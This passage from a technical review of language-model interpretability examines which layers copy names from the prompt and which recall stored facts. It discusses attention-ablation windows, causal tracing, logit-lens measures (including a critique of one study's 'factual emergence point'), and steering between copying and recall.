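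Their other method, "attention lobotomy", sets chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) had introduced a similar method, Value Zeroing, which replaces a token's value vector with zeros and leaves the queries and keys unchanged. Within one layer the two are equivalent, because either way the token adds nothing to the head's output.

### Two groups of late layers

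He and colleagues moved windows of 8, 10 and 12 layers up the stack, using the single-token names and four of the prompts. No window in the first half ever led to the right person. In the second half, the 8-layer windows did best around layer 20, failed around layer 24 and recovered modestly near the top. The 12-layer windows did best near the top, where they came close to full success.

The last twelve layers (24 to 35, counting from 0) don't include layer 20, so a second group of layers must be able to fetch a name. But the 8-layer windows near the top did much worse, so this group may depend partly on layers in the weak region around layer 24.

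To test whether the model needs these layers, they zeroed attention to the name in one 8-layer window at a time and left the rest of the model intact, this time with all five prompts. Doing so caused few or no failures in the first half of the model but many in the second half, mostly in the same two groups. Around layer 24, there were almost no failures in four prompts and relatively few in the fifth.

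Each group can be both sufficient and necessary because He and colleagues define both terms by success rates. A group is sufficient if attention in that group alone substantially raises the rate, and necessary if removing it substantially lowers the rate. Suppose the group around layer 20 could copy 70 of 100 names by itself and the top group could copy 80. Both would be sufficient, but both could also be necessary, because the model could fail on 30 names without the top group and on 20 without the group around layer 20.

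The group around layer 20 has a parallel in Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) selected the sixteen heads whose attention to an earlier occurrence of the current word best predicts what the model will write next. He did this separately on each half of a set of novels. Thirteen heads appeared in both selections, all in layers 15 to 22. This evidence comes from long, ordinary prose, but it concerns how the model continues after a repeated word, not how it answers questions.

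### What early attention contributes

The early layers still play some part. He and colleagues repeated the test with 10-layer windows, but used an unrelated token as the placeholder and let the other layers attend to it. Success generally rose, even though the placeholder now competed with the real name, which should have made the task harder. The rise was largest for windows near the top, where the earlier collapse disappeared.

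They conclude that late layers can extract the name only if early layers have attended to the same position. Early attention might determine where late layers attend, even if the early layers read the wrong name there. But blocking attention in most of the stack also removes part of what the last position normally receives. The improvement could arise because reading any token at the name's position brings the last position's vector closer to normal.

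Independent evidence also indicates that models locate a word in the context before they retrieve it. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. They then copied the vector at the last position from a run on one list into a run on a second list. In Gemma 2 2B, a vector from layers 16 to 18 acted as a pointer, and the model returned a name or object from the second list. A layer or two later, the vector usually contained the answer from the first list. Accuracy fell from 98% to 37% when the last position was blocked from attending to the word in the question ("pie" in this example) in layers 11 to 16, so the model collects what it needs for the pointer before it retrieves the answer.

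### The right person in the wrong words

In another experiment, He and colleagues prevented the other words in the prompt from attending to the name at any layer. The last position could still attend to everything, including the name. Almost half the time, the model identified the right person but didn't copy the name as written, answering "George" for "Orwell", for example.

Some of these answers may be less wrong than the category suggests. One of the paper's examples is "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien", which adds to the exact name but keeps all of it. It's unclear how many of the inexact answers are like this.

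The result also limits what we can conclude from the window experiments. Those experiments always block the other words' attention to the name, and their main measure is the general success rate, which counts "George" as correct. They identify the layers that can recover the person, but not necessarily those that reproduce the exact token.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that the two are separate. They ranked heads by how strongly each copies the next token of a random sequence ("token heads"), and again by how strongly each promotes the later tokens of a name or word before the model has written its first token ("concept heads"). They found little overlap between the two rankings, then replaced the outputs of the top heads in each with their averages.

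In Llama 2 7B, disabling token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but not from translating words or giving synonyms. Disabling concept heads had the reverse effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either change because it had another way to do so. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was meant to repeat, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

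Token heads were spread across the layers but were more common in late ones, which fits with late copying of exact tokens. Concept heads were concentrated somewhat before the middle, which is harder to reconcile with the Qwen3-8B result, where no window in the first half recovered even the right person. A concept that reaches the last position early might fade unless later layers can attend to the name again, or the models might differ.

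A name's vector also seems to identify the person or thing better than it preserves the wording. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) took the vector at the last token of each name in a set of news texts and trained a short prompt that makes the same model write out the name. With only the vector, the best models reproduced the exact name about 65% of the time, and their mistakes were usually close in meaning. Phi-2 improved from 64% to 93% when it could also copy from the original text. Most of these names had several tokens, so the last token's vector had to hold information about the earlier ones, which isn't necessary for "Orwell" because it is a single token.

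Late attention may work well with very little information beyond the token itself. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained 12-layer models in which some layers reused the first layer's value vectors, which contain information about each token but not its context. Prediction error fell from 0.854 to 0.849 bits per byte when the last four layers reused these vectors, but rose to 0.872 when all twelve layers used them. The experiment measured text prediction in small models trained with this change, so it supports the idea of late token copying only indirectly.

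### How the rest of the prompt guides the copy

In the prompt about a friend and the one with the list, blocking the other words' attention often made the model give a wrong name or no name at all, rather than just changing the wording. For example, it answered "Mouse" when the person in the list was "Nobel". In these two prompts, the last position's attention to the name dropped sharply in the late layers, while in the other three it hardly changed. When the researchers restored that attention to its normal strength, almost all the answers named the right person again, though not always in the exact words.

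Word order may explain why performance dropped most on these two prompts, since tokens can't attend to later ones. In the other three, the name follows words such as "the person's name is", so its vector can already include its role. In "Einstein is my friend", the words that give the role come after the name. The model has to link the name to "friend" at those later words, which the experiment prevents.

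He and colleagues restored the other words' attention to the name in just two layers at a time (5 and 6, 12 and 13, or 19 and 20). Each pair repaired much of the damage, substantially raising the exact success rate on both prompts, and layers 5 and 6 helped most. This explains why removing this attention from an 8-layer window in the first half did little harm, even though early attention can be useful. The other words could still attend to the name in the remaining layers.

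The other words don't seem to pass on the name itself. When the researchers blocked the last position's attention to the name but not to the other words, almost every answer was wrong. Adding a short description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", produced substantially more correct answers, though most were still wrong. A false description didn't help, and "a human" helped very little. Some information about the name must have reached the description's tokens, because "a physicist" could equally describe Newton.

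### Does copying finish early?

If late layers only consolidated information, removing their attention to a name should have done little harm. In Qwen3-8B, however, the removal that did little harm was in the first half of the layers. The two sets of results still conflict only in part, because the top third of a 36-layer model begins at layer 24, and the group around layer 20 therefore lies below the region where swapping Italy for France had no effect. That group could also explain why a shortened Qwen model can still look words up in a dictionary. Only the group near the top contradicts the idea that copying is finished before the top third.

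The difference in tasks probably explains much of that remaining conflict. To recall a capital, a model can retrieve the relevant information from the country's position once and then do the rest of the computation at the last position. Copying requires the model to produce one particular token, which it can get directly from the prompt as late as the final layers. The failures on SQuAD fit this explanation. But the experiments also used different models and interventions, and nobody has yet run the window test on capitals and copied names in the same model.

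All the copying results come from one model and very short prompts. For the window test, He and colleagues used an easier subset of the examples, leaving out those where blocking the other words' attention was enough to produce a wrong name or malformed text. Most of the people named are also famous. A model can answer "George" for "Orwell" only because it knows who Orwell was, and it would have no such alternative for an unfamiliar name. The prompts also never contradict what the model knows, so copying never competes with recall.

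### States the model never meets in normal use

The window test also puts the model in an artificial state. The vectors it inserts come from real runs, but in normal use an "x" in the prompt would never change to "Einstein" halfway through the layers. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions produce vectors outside the range a model normally produces. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but "pernicious" if the unusual vector activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, because the model can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

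Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens by keeping the activity of later neurons within its normal range and checking whether the answer survived. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in single neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, an older relative of the model in the copying study, about 30% did for one intervention on subject–verb agreement. That intervention used directions chosen to change the answer while avoiding those the model normally uses, so it was much more likely to find an abnormal pathway than transferring a complete vector would be. The test can miss abnormal combinations of activity when each neuron is within its normal range.

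The removal experiment is a useful check because it inserts no vectors from other runs. Zeroing attention is also artificial, and could cause failures by damaging the model generally. But general damage wouldn't easily explain why removing attention from eight layers does so much harm around layer 20 and near the top, and so little around layer 24.

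## When a recalled fact becomes readable

A model can copy a name from the prompt as late as the last few layers. To recall a fact, it has to retrieve the fact from its weights and then move it to the last position, and removing late layers can interrupt either step. The standard account places retrieval mostly in the early and middle layers and the transfer later. Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, argues that most facts become readable only in the last layer, but the measure used does not distinguish facts that become readable late from facts that never do.

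### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find which intermediate vectors matter for recalling a fact. It compares three runs, shown here for GPT-2 XL and the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of":

1. The model reads the prompt normally and gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93. The researcher saves all the vectors.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here the tokens of "Eiffel". The probability of "Paris" falls to about 0.1.
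3. The model reads the noisy prompt again, but the researcher restores the saved vector at one position and one layer. The layers above continue from there.

The effect of the restored vector is the recovery it produces:

indirect effect = P("Paris") in run 3 − P("Paris") in run 2

If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.6, its indirect effect would be 0.5. Researchers repeat the third run for every position and layer. They can also restore only the attention output or only the feed-forward output, usually over several neighbouring layers at once.

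In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, restoring the vector helps most at the last token of "Eiffel", from about layer 10 to layer 20, and at the last position, from about layer 30 on. Across many facts, Meng and colleagues found that feed-forward parts mattered most at the subject and attention mattered most at the last position. They concluded that the model stores facts in the feed-forward parts of its middle layers, and developed ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one such part.

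The effect at the last position may seem trivial when the whole vector is restored, since a vector just below the output should already contain the answer. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* that this applies less to restoring only the attention output. When that also works, it is evidence that late attention brings in something the answer needs.

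Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit. If tracing showed where a fact is stored, the layer with the largest effect should be the best one. One possible explanation is that an edit only has to add the new answer to the residual stream at a point where later layers can use it, so it could succeed in a layer that never held the old fact. Tracing also can't show that the model stores a fact at a given point, only that the information passes through it, because a restored vector includes everything the layers below it added.

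The results also vary with the model and the settings. Fierro and colleagues followed Meng and colleagues in using noise with three times the standard deviation of the subject embeddings. Among multilingual models, they found the early feed-forward region in EuroLLM but not in XGLM, even for English facts. Gao used noise with ten times the standard deviation of the embeddings on Pythia-1.4B, and the first layer's feed-forward part had the largest effect on all eight prompts.

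### Three steps of recall

Geva and colleagues described in 2023 how early layers add attributes of the subject, such as its city and country, to the vector at "Eiffel Tower". Information about the relation ("is located in the city of") reaches the last position, followed by information about the subject. Attention in the later layers then extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

On this account, the model can hold a fact long before a lens at the last position shows it. The middle layers may already have added "Paris" to the vector at "Eiffel Tower", but attention still has to move it to the last position. Cutting the model between these two steps would remove the answer even though much of the retrieval was already done.

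Fierro and colleagues tested the account on multilingual models by blocking the last position's attention to different words, in windows covering about 18% of the layers. As in GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the subject did the most harm in later layers. But the relation did not clearly arrive before the subject. In XGLM, blocking attention to the words outside the subject did the most harm in the early layers but continued to do harm until the end. In EuroLLM, it did the most harm in two regions, one early and one late.

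They also decoded the output of each attention and feed-forward part at the last position, and counted an "extraction event" whenever the top token was the word the model eventually gave. In both XGLM and EuroLLM, feed-forward parts did much of the extraction, although attention dominated on English prompts. For most languages, feed-forward parts often extracted the answer when no earlier attention part had done so, which means they weren't merely repeating words from attention. A fact can therefore become readable through feed-forward parts as well as through late attention.

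Fierro and colleagues took the last position's vector from an English prompt and inserted it into a run on a prompt in another language. The inserted vector determined which relation the model applied to the second prompt's subject and which language it answered in. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the vector first contained only the relation, and later layers added the output language. So in some layers before the answer appears, the last position holds what to look up and how to express it, which the model then applies to the subject.

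### Memorised phrases and facts

Some completions that come from the weights don't need an enriched subject. GPT-2 XL can complete "From Wikipedia, the free" with "encyclopedia" without retrieving any attribute of Wikipedia, because the phrase appeared so often in its training data. Causal tracing on about 40 prompts suggests that information tends to move from the disturbed word to the last position around layers 10 to 15 for memorised phrases and around layer 30 for facts.

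The transfer also came earlier for strings such as ".co.uk" or the digits of pi, where it was centred on layers 7 to 13, than for phrases in plain English, where it was centred on layers 15 to 22. For facts such as the capital of Wales, it fell between layers 25 and 35. One possible reason is that "free" after "Wikipedia, the" is enough to predict the next word, whereas the model first has to add information about the country to the vector at "Wales".

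With so few prompts, other explanations remain possible. The factual prompts usually had more words between the subject and the end, although changing this distance in a few examples made little difference. The model was also more confident about the phrases, and this confidence is harder to separate from memorisation.

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that memorisation depends mainly on attention in late layers. They worked with GPT-Neo and Pythia models of 1.3 to 12 billion parameters and, for each family, collected 15,000 training passages that its models could recite. They then made every token attend only to itself, in one layer at a time. The altered attention still adds a vector to the residual stream, but it moves no information between positions. They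 say that setting the attention output to zero instead would have made the models produce gibberish.

Doing this in many of the late layers of GPT-Neo 1.3B greatly reduced the share of passages it recited exactly, and barely lowered its scores on language and reasoning benchmarks. In early layers, the same change also stopped the recitation, but benchmark scores fell to chance and the text became incoherent. The loss of a single late layer affected larger models less.

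Menta and colleagues then bypassed attention in a whole quarter of the layers at once. Exact recitation fell to nearly zero whichever quarter they chose. The last quarter differed only in that the models kept more of their other abilities without it. Reciting these passages therefore requires attention in every quarter of the layers, and the experiment doesn't show that memorised text is stored in the late ones.

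The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks. The trace in GPT-2 XL follows one word's influence on the next token of a short, very common phrase. Recitation required GPT-Neo to reproduce 50 tokens exactly after a 150-token prompt, and Pythia to reproduce 32 after a 32-token prompt. If bypassing a layer left each token right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting 50 in a row right would be 0.97^50, or about 22%. Slight damage to each prediction can therefore prevent exact recitation while barely affecting a choice among a few options. Long passages also tend to repeat names from their opening, so the loss of copying in late layers could contribute. GPT-2 XL could retrieve the word that triggers a stock phrase in early layers and still need attention in late layers to recite a long passage.

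Unlike these two experiments, the one that edited OLMo-2's late feed-forward weights compared long recitation with factual recall. The edit removed most recitation but left most recall intact, which is further evidence against treating the two as a single ability.

### Facts that seem to arrive in the last layer

Gao's study tries to measure over many questions how late facts become readable. It defines the "factual emergence point" of a question as the first layer where the logit lens ranks the first token of the correct answer a among the top k tokens, with k = 10:

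emergence point = smallest l such that rank of a in W_U · Norm(h_l) ≤ 10

If the token doesn't enter the top ten before the last layer, the measure assigns the last layer. Gao calls these cases "late crystallization". The questions come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions.

| Model | Layers | Average emergence point | Answers assigned to the last layer |
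|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 30.8 | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 27.4 | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 27.3 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46.0 | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 29.4 | 71.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 26.3 | 27.1% |

Gao concludes that facts remain distributed and implicit through most of the model's layers, then abruptly become explicit. If that were right, removing even one layer would prevent the model from recalling most facts.

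### Late or never

The trouble is the rule for answers that don't appear. Suppose that the correct answers to three questions have these ranks in a model with 28 layers:

| Question | Layer 20 | Layer 27 | Layer 28 | Emergence point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 300 | 40 | 1 | 28 |
| C | 900 | 700 | 500 | 28 |

The measure does not distinguish B from C, although only the answer to B appears late. The model never gives the answer to C, and may not have stored it. Gao's table labels the last-layer row "final / never", which covers both cases.

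The second kind could be very common, because the study counts all 817 questions, including those the model gets wrong. Given one true option and several false ones, Qwen2.5-7B chose the true one on 181 questions (22%). The measure assigned 702 answers to the last layer, so at least 521 of those, nearly three quarters, come from questions where the model chose a false option.

Some of those 521 answers may have entered the top ten. The multiple-choice score compares whole options, so the first word of a true answer can rank highly even when a false option scores higher. Gao doesn't report how many answers enter the top ten at the last layer itself, so we can't distinguish answers that enter late from those that never do.

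Raising k, even to 100, doesn't solve the problem, because an answer the model never gives can also stay outside the top 100. With k = 100, 64.7% of the answers in Qwen2.5-7B still never appeared before the last layer, which Gao presents as a sign that the finding is robust.

The first token is also a poor measure of whether a model has recalled these facts, because TruthfulQA's correct answers are mostly phrases or sentences. For example, the reference answer to what happens if you eat watermelon seeds is that they pass through the digestive system, and it begins with "The". A high rank for "The" would not show whether the model has recalled what happens to the seeds, and a model about to reply "Nothing happens" would also be correct, even though its first word is different.

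Mistral chose the true option on only 20% of questions, slightly less often than Qwen2.5-7B, yet the first token of the correct answer entered its top ten before the last layer in 73% of cases. So low accuracy can't explain the differences between models, and an early emergence point doesn't mean that the model has recalled the fact.

Gao suggests that Mistral's answers appear earlier because it uses sliding-window attention, in which each layer attends only to a limited stretch of recent text. But Mistral 7B's window is 4,096 tokens, far longer than any of these questions, so it excludes nothing here. The difference may instead come from the tokeniser. Most tokenisers have separate tokens for "The" with and without a preceding space, and of the five families only Mistral's adds the space automatically. If Gao looked up the answers without a space, the other models were scored on a token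 that rarely fits after a prompt. Gao doesn't specify this, so it is a guess, but it would help explain why none of the 817 answers ranked first before the last layer in Qwen2.5-7B.

### The checks

Gao trained a tuned lens for Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 samples of Wikipedia text to test whether the result was an artifact of the logit lens. The tuned lens assigned 85.7% of the answers to the last layer, nearly the same as the logit lens's 85.9%.

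The two lenses find about the same number of early answers, but mostly for different questions. Each found about 14% of the answers before the last layer, and they gave the same emergence point for 74.9% of the questions, so at most about 3% of the questions can have had early answers with both lenses. Random picks would overlap on about 2%. Judging from the average emergence points, the early answers also appeared at different depths, around layer 23 on average with the logit lens and around layer 8 with the tuned lens. A tuned lens tends to show very common words in low layers, so many of its early "facts" may just be answers that begin with such a word.

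This check can't distinguish answers that appear late from answers that are missing. A tuned lens approximates the model's final output, so a good one should not show an answer that is absent from that output.

Gao also removed the final normalisation, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B didn't change. Gao takes this as evidence that late emergence is a property of the residual stream, but the result was almost guaranteed, because dividing a vector by its size multiplies every logit by the same positive number and doesn't change their ranking. By the same reasoning, making the normalised vector 1.5 times larger should have changed nothing, but Gao reports that it raised the share of last-layer answers to 95.7% and doesn't explain how a uniform scaling could do this.

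The sentiment control was meant to show that late emergence is specific to facts. Gao ran the same measure on SST-2, where the model has to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and compared the results with those from 200 of the factual questions:

| Model | Last-layer answers, sentiment | Last-layer answers, facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5% | 84.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 70.4% |
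| Pythia-6.9B | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 100.0% | 89.8% |

Gao leaves Pythia and Gemma out of the comparison because they could not do the sentiment task without worked examples. These two models show the flaw most clearly, since both score 100% for giving the right answer late even though neither can give it. The same could be happening on TruthfulQA, where all the models that Gao scored did badly.

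The low rates in Qwen and Mistral are also easier to achieve than they look, because with only two labels, both can be in the top ten before either is clearly more probable than the other. Gupta and colleagues saw the valid options rise together in the first half of the layers. The control may therefore measure when the model prepares to output a label rather than when it has classified the sentence.

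Gao also contrasts different kinds of question. In Qwen2.5-7B, answers in the Logical Falsehood category emerged at layer 22.1 on average, but those in History, Psychology and Weather all had an emergence point of exactly 28, the last layer. Gao suggests that models can compute the former and have to recall the latter. But missing answers would also produce a category in which no answer ever appears before the last layer. In a pilot with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of last-layer answers fell from 85.9% to 37.3%, which fits this explanation too. Instruction tuning could have moved the facts to earlier layers, but it could more simply have changed how often the model begins its reply with the expected word.

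A better measure would count only answers that the model gives. Gupta and colleagues did this for Pythia-6.9B, using simpler facts and a tuned lens, and found that single-token answers first reached the top rank about halfway through the layers on average. The different prompts and lenses prevent a direct comparison, but that result would be hard to reconcile with a model in which 93% of facts were unreadable until layer 32. Recalled facts probably become readable in the second half of many models, as the three-step account predicts, but Gao's percentages don't establish that most become readable only at the last layer.

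### Why MMLU looks even later

On 1,200 MMLU questions, Gao found that 98.2% of correct answers never entered Qwen2.5-7B's top ten predictions before the last layer. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, kept nearly all of its MMLU score with 14 of its 32 layers removed. These results come from different models, but both could also hold in a single model, for two reasons.

Gao doesn't state whether the measure ranked the answer's letter or its text. Text seems likelier, because in other tests of similar models the letters reach the top of the ranking well before the last layer. If the prompt ends with "Answer:" after four lettered options, a model that has chosen "Access Point" will write "B". The word "Access" could then remain outside the top ten at every layer, including the last, and a measure that ranked the text would count the question as late.

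Even if Gao did rank the letters, the two scores would have different requirements. A shortened Llama is right if the correct letter outranks the other three, whereas a letter reaches Qwen's top ten only if it outranks all but nine of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Unrelated words could outrank the right letter until later layers removed them, as in the shortened Qwen model's dictionary lookups.

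### A fact with several paths

A fact may also have no single layer at which it appears. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied recall in individual neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward part computes one number, and the part adds that neuron's fixed vector, multiplied by the number, to the residual stream. They examined what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

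A model usually kept giving the right answer unless researchers altered a large number of neurons. Most of those neurons represented something connected with the fact, so recall follows several interpretable paths. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, contributes "John" to the answer for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Truncating the model below that layer would remove this contribution, though other neurons might still contribute enough to produce "John" in both cases.

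If a model still recalls a fact after losing a few neurons, the remaining paths may have been enough on their own, or later layers may have compensated, as McGrath and colleagues observed on factual prompts in Chinchilla.

Gao's results on attention heads may not be evidence of distributed recall either. Disabling any one head in the layer identified as where the answer emerged did almost the same damage as disabling any other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most influential tenth of the heads accounted for 7.3% of the damage, compared with 7.1% if it were spread evenly. But for most questions that layer was the last one by default. If the answer wasn't emerging there, disabling heads would only move it around among the low ranks, and no head would stand out.

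Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found more concentrated effects. They studied questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons carried individual steps, such as finding the state, and steering them changed the answer. This is compatible with a fact surviving the loss of a few neurons, because removing them takes away one source of support for the right answer, while steering them towards another state adds support for a wrong one. Similarly, a transplant in a block of Qwen3.5 could redirect an answer that the model still gave when that block was removed.

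If many paths add to the same answer, recall should survive scattered damage better than truncation. Suppose that groups of neurons in layers 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30 each add 2 to the logit of "Paris", and that its closest rival has a logit of 5 in every case. "Paris" gets 10 in the intact model and 6 without any two of the groups, so it still ranks first. A cut after layer 20 removes three groups and leaves "Paris" with 4, so the model outputs the rival, even though no single missing group was necessary. Facts with larger leads would survive the removal of more layers, so accuracy over many facts would decline gradually as layers are removed, and no single layer would be where the model stores or retrieves them.

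## When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Most of the experiments so far tested copying and recall on different prompts, which could explain some of the differences between the two. Prompts that contain a false statement avoid this problem. If a prompt includes the statement that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about Poland's capital, a model can copy "London" or recall "Warsaw", and researchers can compare the two answers at every layer of a single run. One answer usually scores clearly higher than the other only in the second half of the layers, although the model may have had the information for both much earlier.

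### Two answers in one run

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts containing a false statement about a country's capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about what the capital is. Each prompt ends with "A:", so the answer comes next.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, applied the logit lens to the last position of such prompts. At each layer l, they compared the first tokens of the two cities:

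gap at l = log P_l("London") − log P_l("Warsaw")

A positive gap favours the copied answer and a negative gap favours the recalled one. Both probabilities come from the same softmax, so the gap is simply the difference between the two logits, and no other word affects it. Some invented logits for a model with 32 layers show what it measures:

| Layer | "London" | "Warsaw" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
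| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 24 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 32 | 15 | 11 | 4 |

At the last layer, "London" scores 4 higher than "Warsaw", which makes it about 55 times as probable (e⁴). The gap is zero at layers 8 and 16, but if most other words score around 0, both cities are already readable at layer 16. The gap therefore shows when one answer pulls ahead of the other, but not when either becomes readable.

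The test also requires a model that can recall the fact. Without a false statement in the prompt, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not recall who wrote the books that Fouilhé and colleagues asked about. If one of those models repeats a false author from the prompt, it is not overriding a recalled answer.

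### Heads that copy and heads that suppress

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tracked the true and false answers through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt states a false version of a fact, then repeats the sentence without the answer, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used 10,000 such prompts based on CounterFact, a dataset of facts with false alternatives. GPT-2 small scored the false answer higher than the true one on 96% of them.

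In the early layers, the true answer scored highest at the subject ("iPhone"), and the false one scored highest at the position where it appeared in the prompt. At the last position, both scores rose from layer to layer, and the false answer's score began to rise above the true one's after the fifth layer. Attention contributed more to this lead than the feed-forward parts did.

Several heads in layers 9 and 10, counting from 0, strongly favoured the false answer. Two others, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, accounted for almost 70% of the total contribution against it. These two heads also attended to "Google", but they lowered its score instead of raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%. The model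 can therefore give the recalled answer because it suppresses the copied one, without retrieving anything more from its weights.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results in both models but found problems in the data. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, so recall competed only weakly with copying on many of the others. More than half of the prompts were about either vehicles or computers and electronics, where the product's name usually begins with its maker's, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". On those prompts, the model could copy the true answer too. Boosting the two heads made most answers true in only three categories, including these two.

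Changing the wording of the prompt had about as large an effect as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 50% of prompts instead of 5%, though on a somewhat different set of facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either more heads contribute to the answer in that model, or the logit lens failed to identify the important ones.

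Other work also suggests that heads do not divide neatly into two groups. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes only slightly. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), by contrast, describes separate "memory heads" and "context heads" in later layers, and uses pruning to control which source the model follows.

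### Steering between copying and recall

Instead of changing individual heads, researchers can add a fixed vector to the residual stream, which is known as steering. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built such vectors from 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of fact. One example concerns Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica. A relevant but false sentence places the ridge in the Americas, while an irrelevant sentence mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. At each layer, they averaged the model's vectors for each type of sentence and took the difference:

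v_l = average for irrelevant sentences − average for relevant sentences

steered h_l = h_l + α v_l

A positive α should make the model treat the sentence as irrelevant and recall the answer. A negative α should make it copy.

To test the switch to recall, they stated the false answer as a fact, which the models almost always copied, and added the vector with α = 30. To test the switch to copying, they used vague sentences such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry", which the models normally ignored, and set α to −3. In both tests they steered at the tokens of the false answer. The table gives the success rate at the best layer on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

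| Model | To recall, question first | To recall, false answer first | To copying, question first | To copying, false answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 66% | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| T5Gemma 2B | 74% | 70% | 46% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 52% | 15% | 8% |

(For T5Gemma's 46%, the paper also gives 54%.)

Steering toward recall succeeded more often than steering toward copying, but the paper claims that copying is easier to induce, based on other measures. Steering toward copying needed a multiplier only a tenth as large and barely affected fluency, while steering toward recall made the models' text much less fluent. Copying could also be induced by steering at the false answer, the subject or the last token, whereas recall could be induced only at the false answer.

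Farahani and colleagues explain the difference this way: the vector can induce copying just by drawing attention back to a word still in the prompt, but to induce recall it must suppress a strong copying signal so that the model gives a weaker stored answer. In Gemma, steering at the false answer reduced later attention to it and increased attention to the subject, after which the true answer overtook the false one.

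However, the comparison favours copying in some ways. The models had instructions to copy the answer from the text if it was there and otherwise use their own knowledge, which may have made copying easier to trigger. The multipliers are also hard to compare because, in Gemma, recall worked best at layer 6 and copying at layer 12, and the vectors at those layers may differ in length.

It's also unclear what the vector represents. The irrelevant sentences never mention the subject, so the vector could partly encode whether the subject appears. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) avoids this problem by keeping the false statement and the question the same and changing only an instruction about which source to follow.

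Yu and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B. Multiplying the output of one head in layer 15 by −0.7 raised the share of copied capitals from 26% to 86%. Their best attempt to increase recall raised the share of recalled capitals only from 43% to 50%. The head mainly promotes geographical words, and changing it did not have the same effect on the more varied facts in CounterFact.

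The asymmetry may not be general. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, steered Qwen2.5-7B with a vector derived from the difference between confident and doubtful wording. One prompt states that the grass is "definitely purple", and another calls the same claim an unverified rumour. Adding the vector at layer 21 of 28 raised the share of copied answers from 14% to 76% on doubtful prompts. Subtracting it, with a slightly smaller multiplier, lowered the share from 90% to 6% on confident prompts. Recall was therefore at least as easy to induce as copying. But the experiment only compared the scores of twelve colours, so it would not have shown any damage to fluency.

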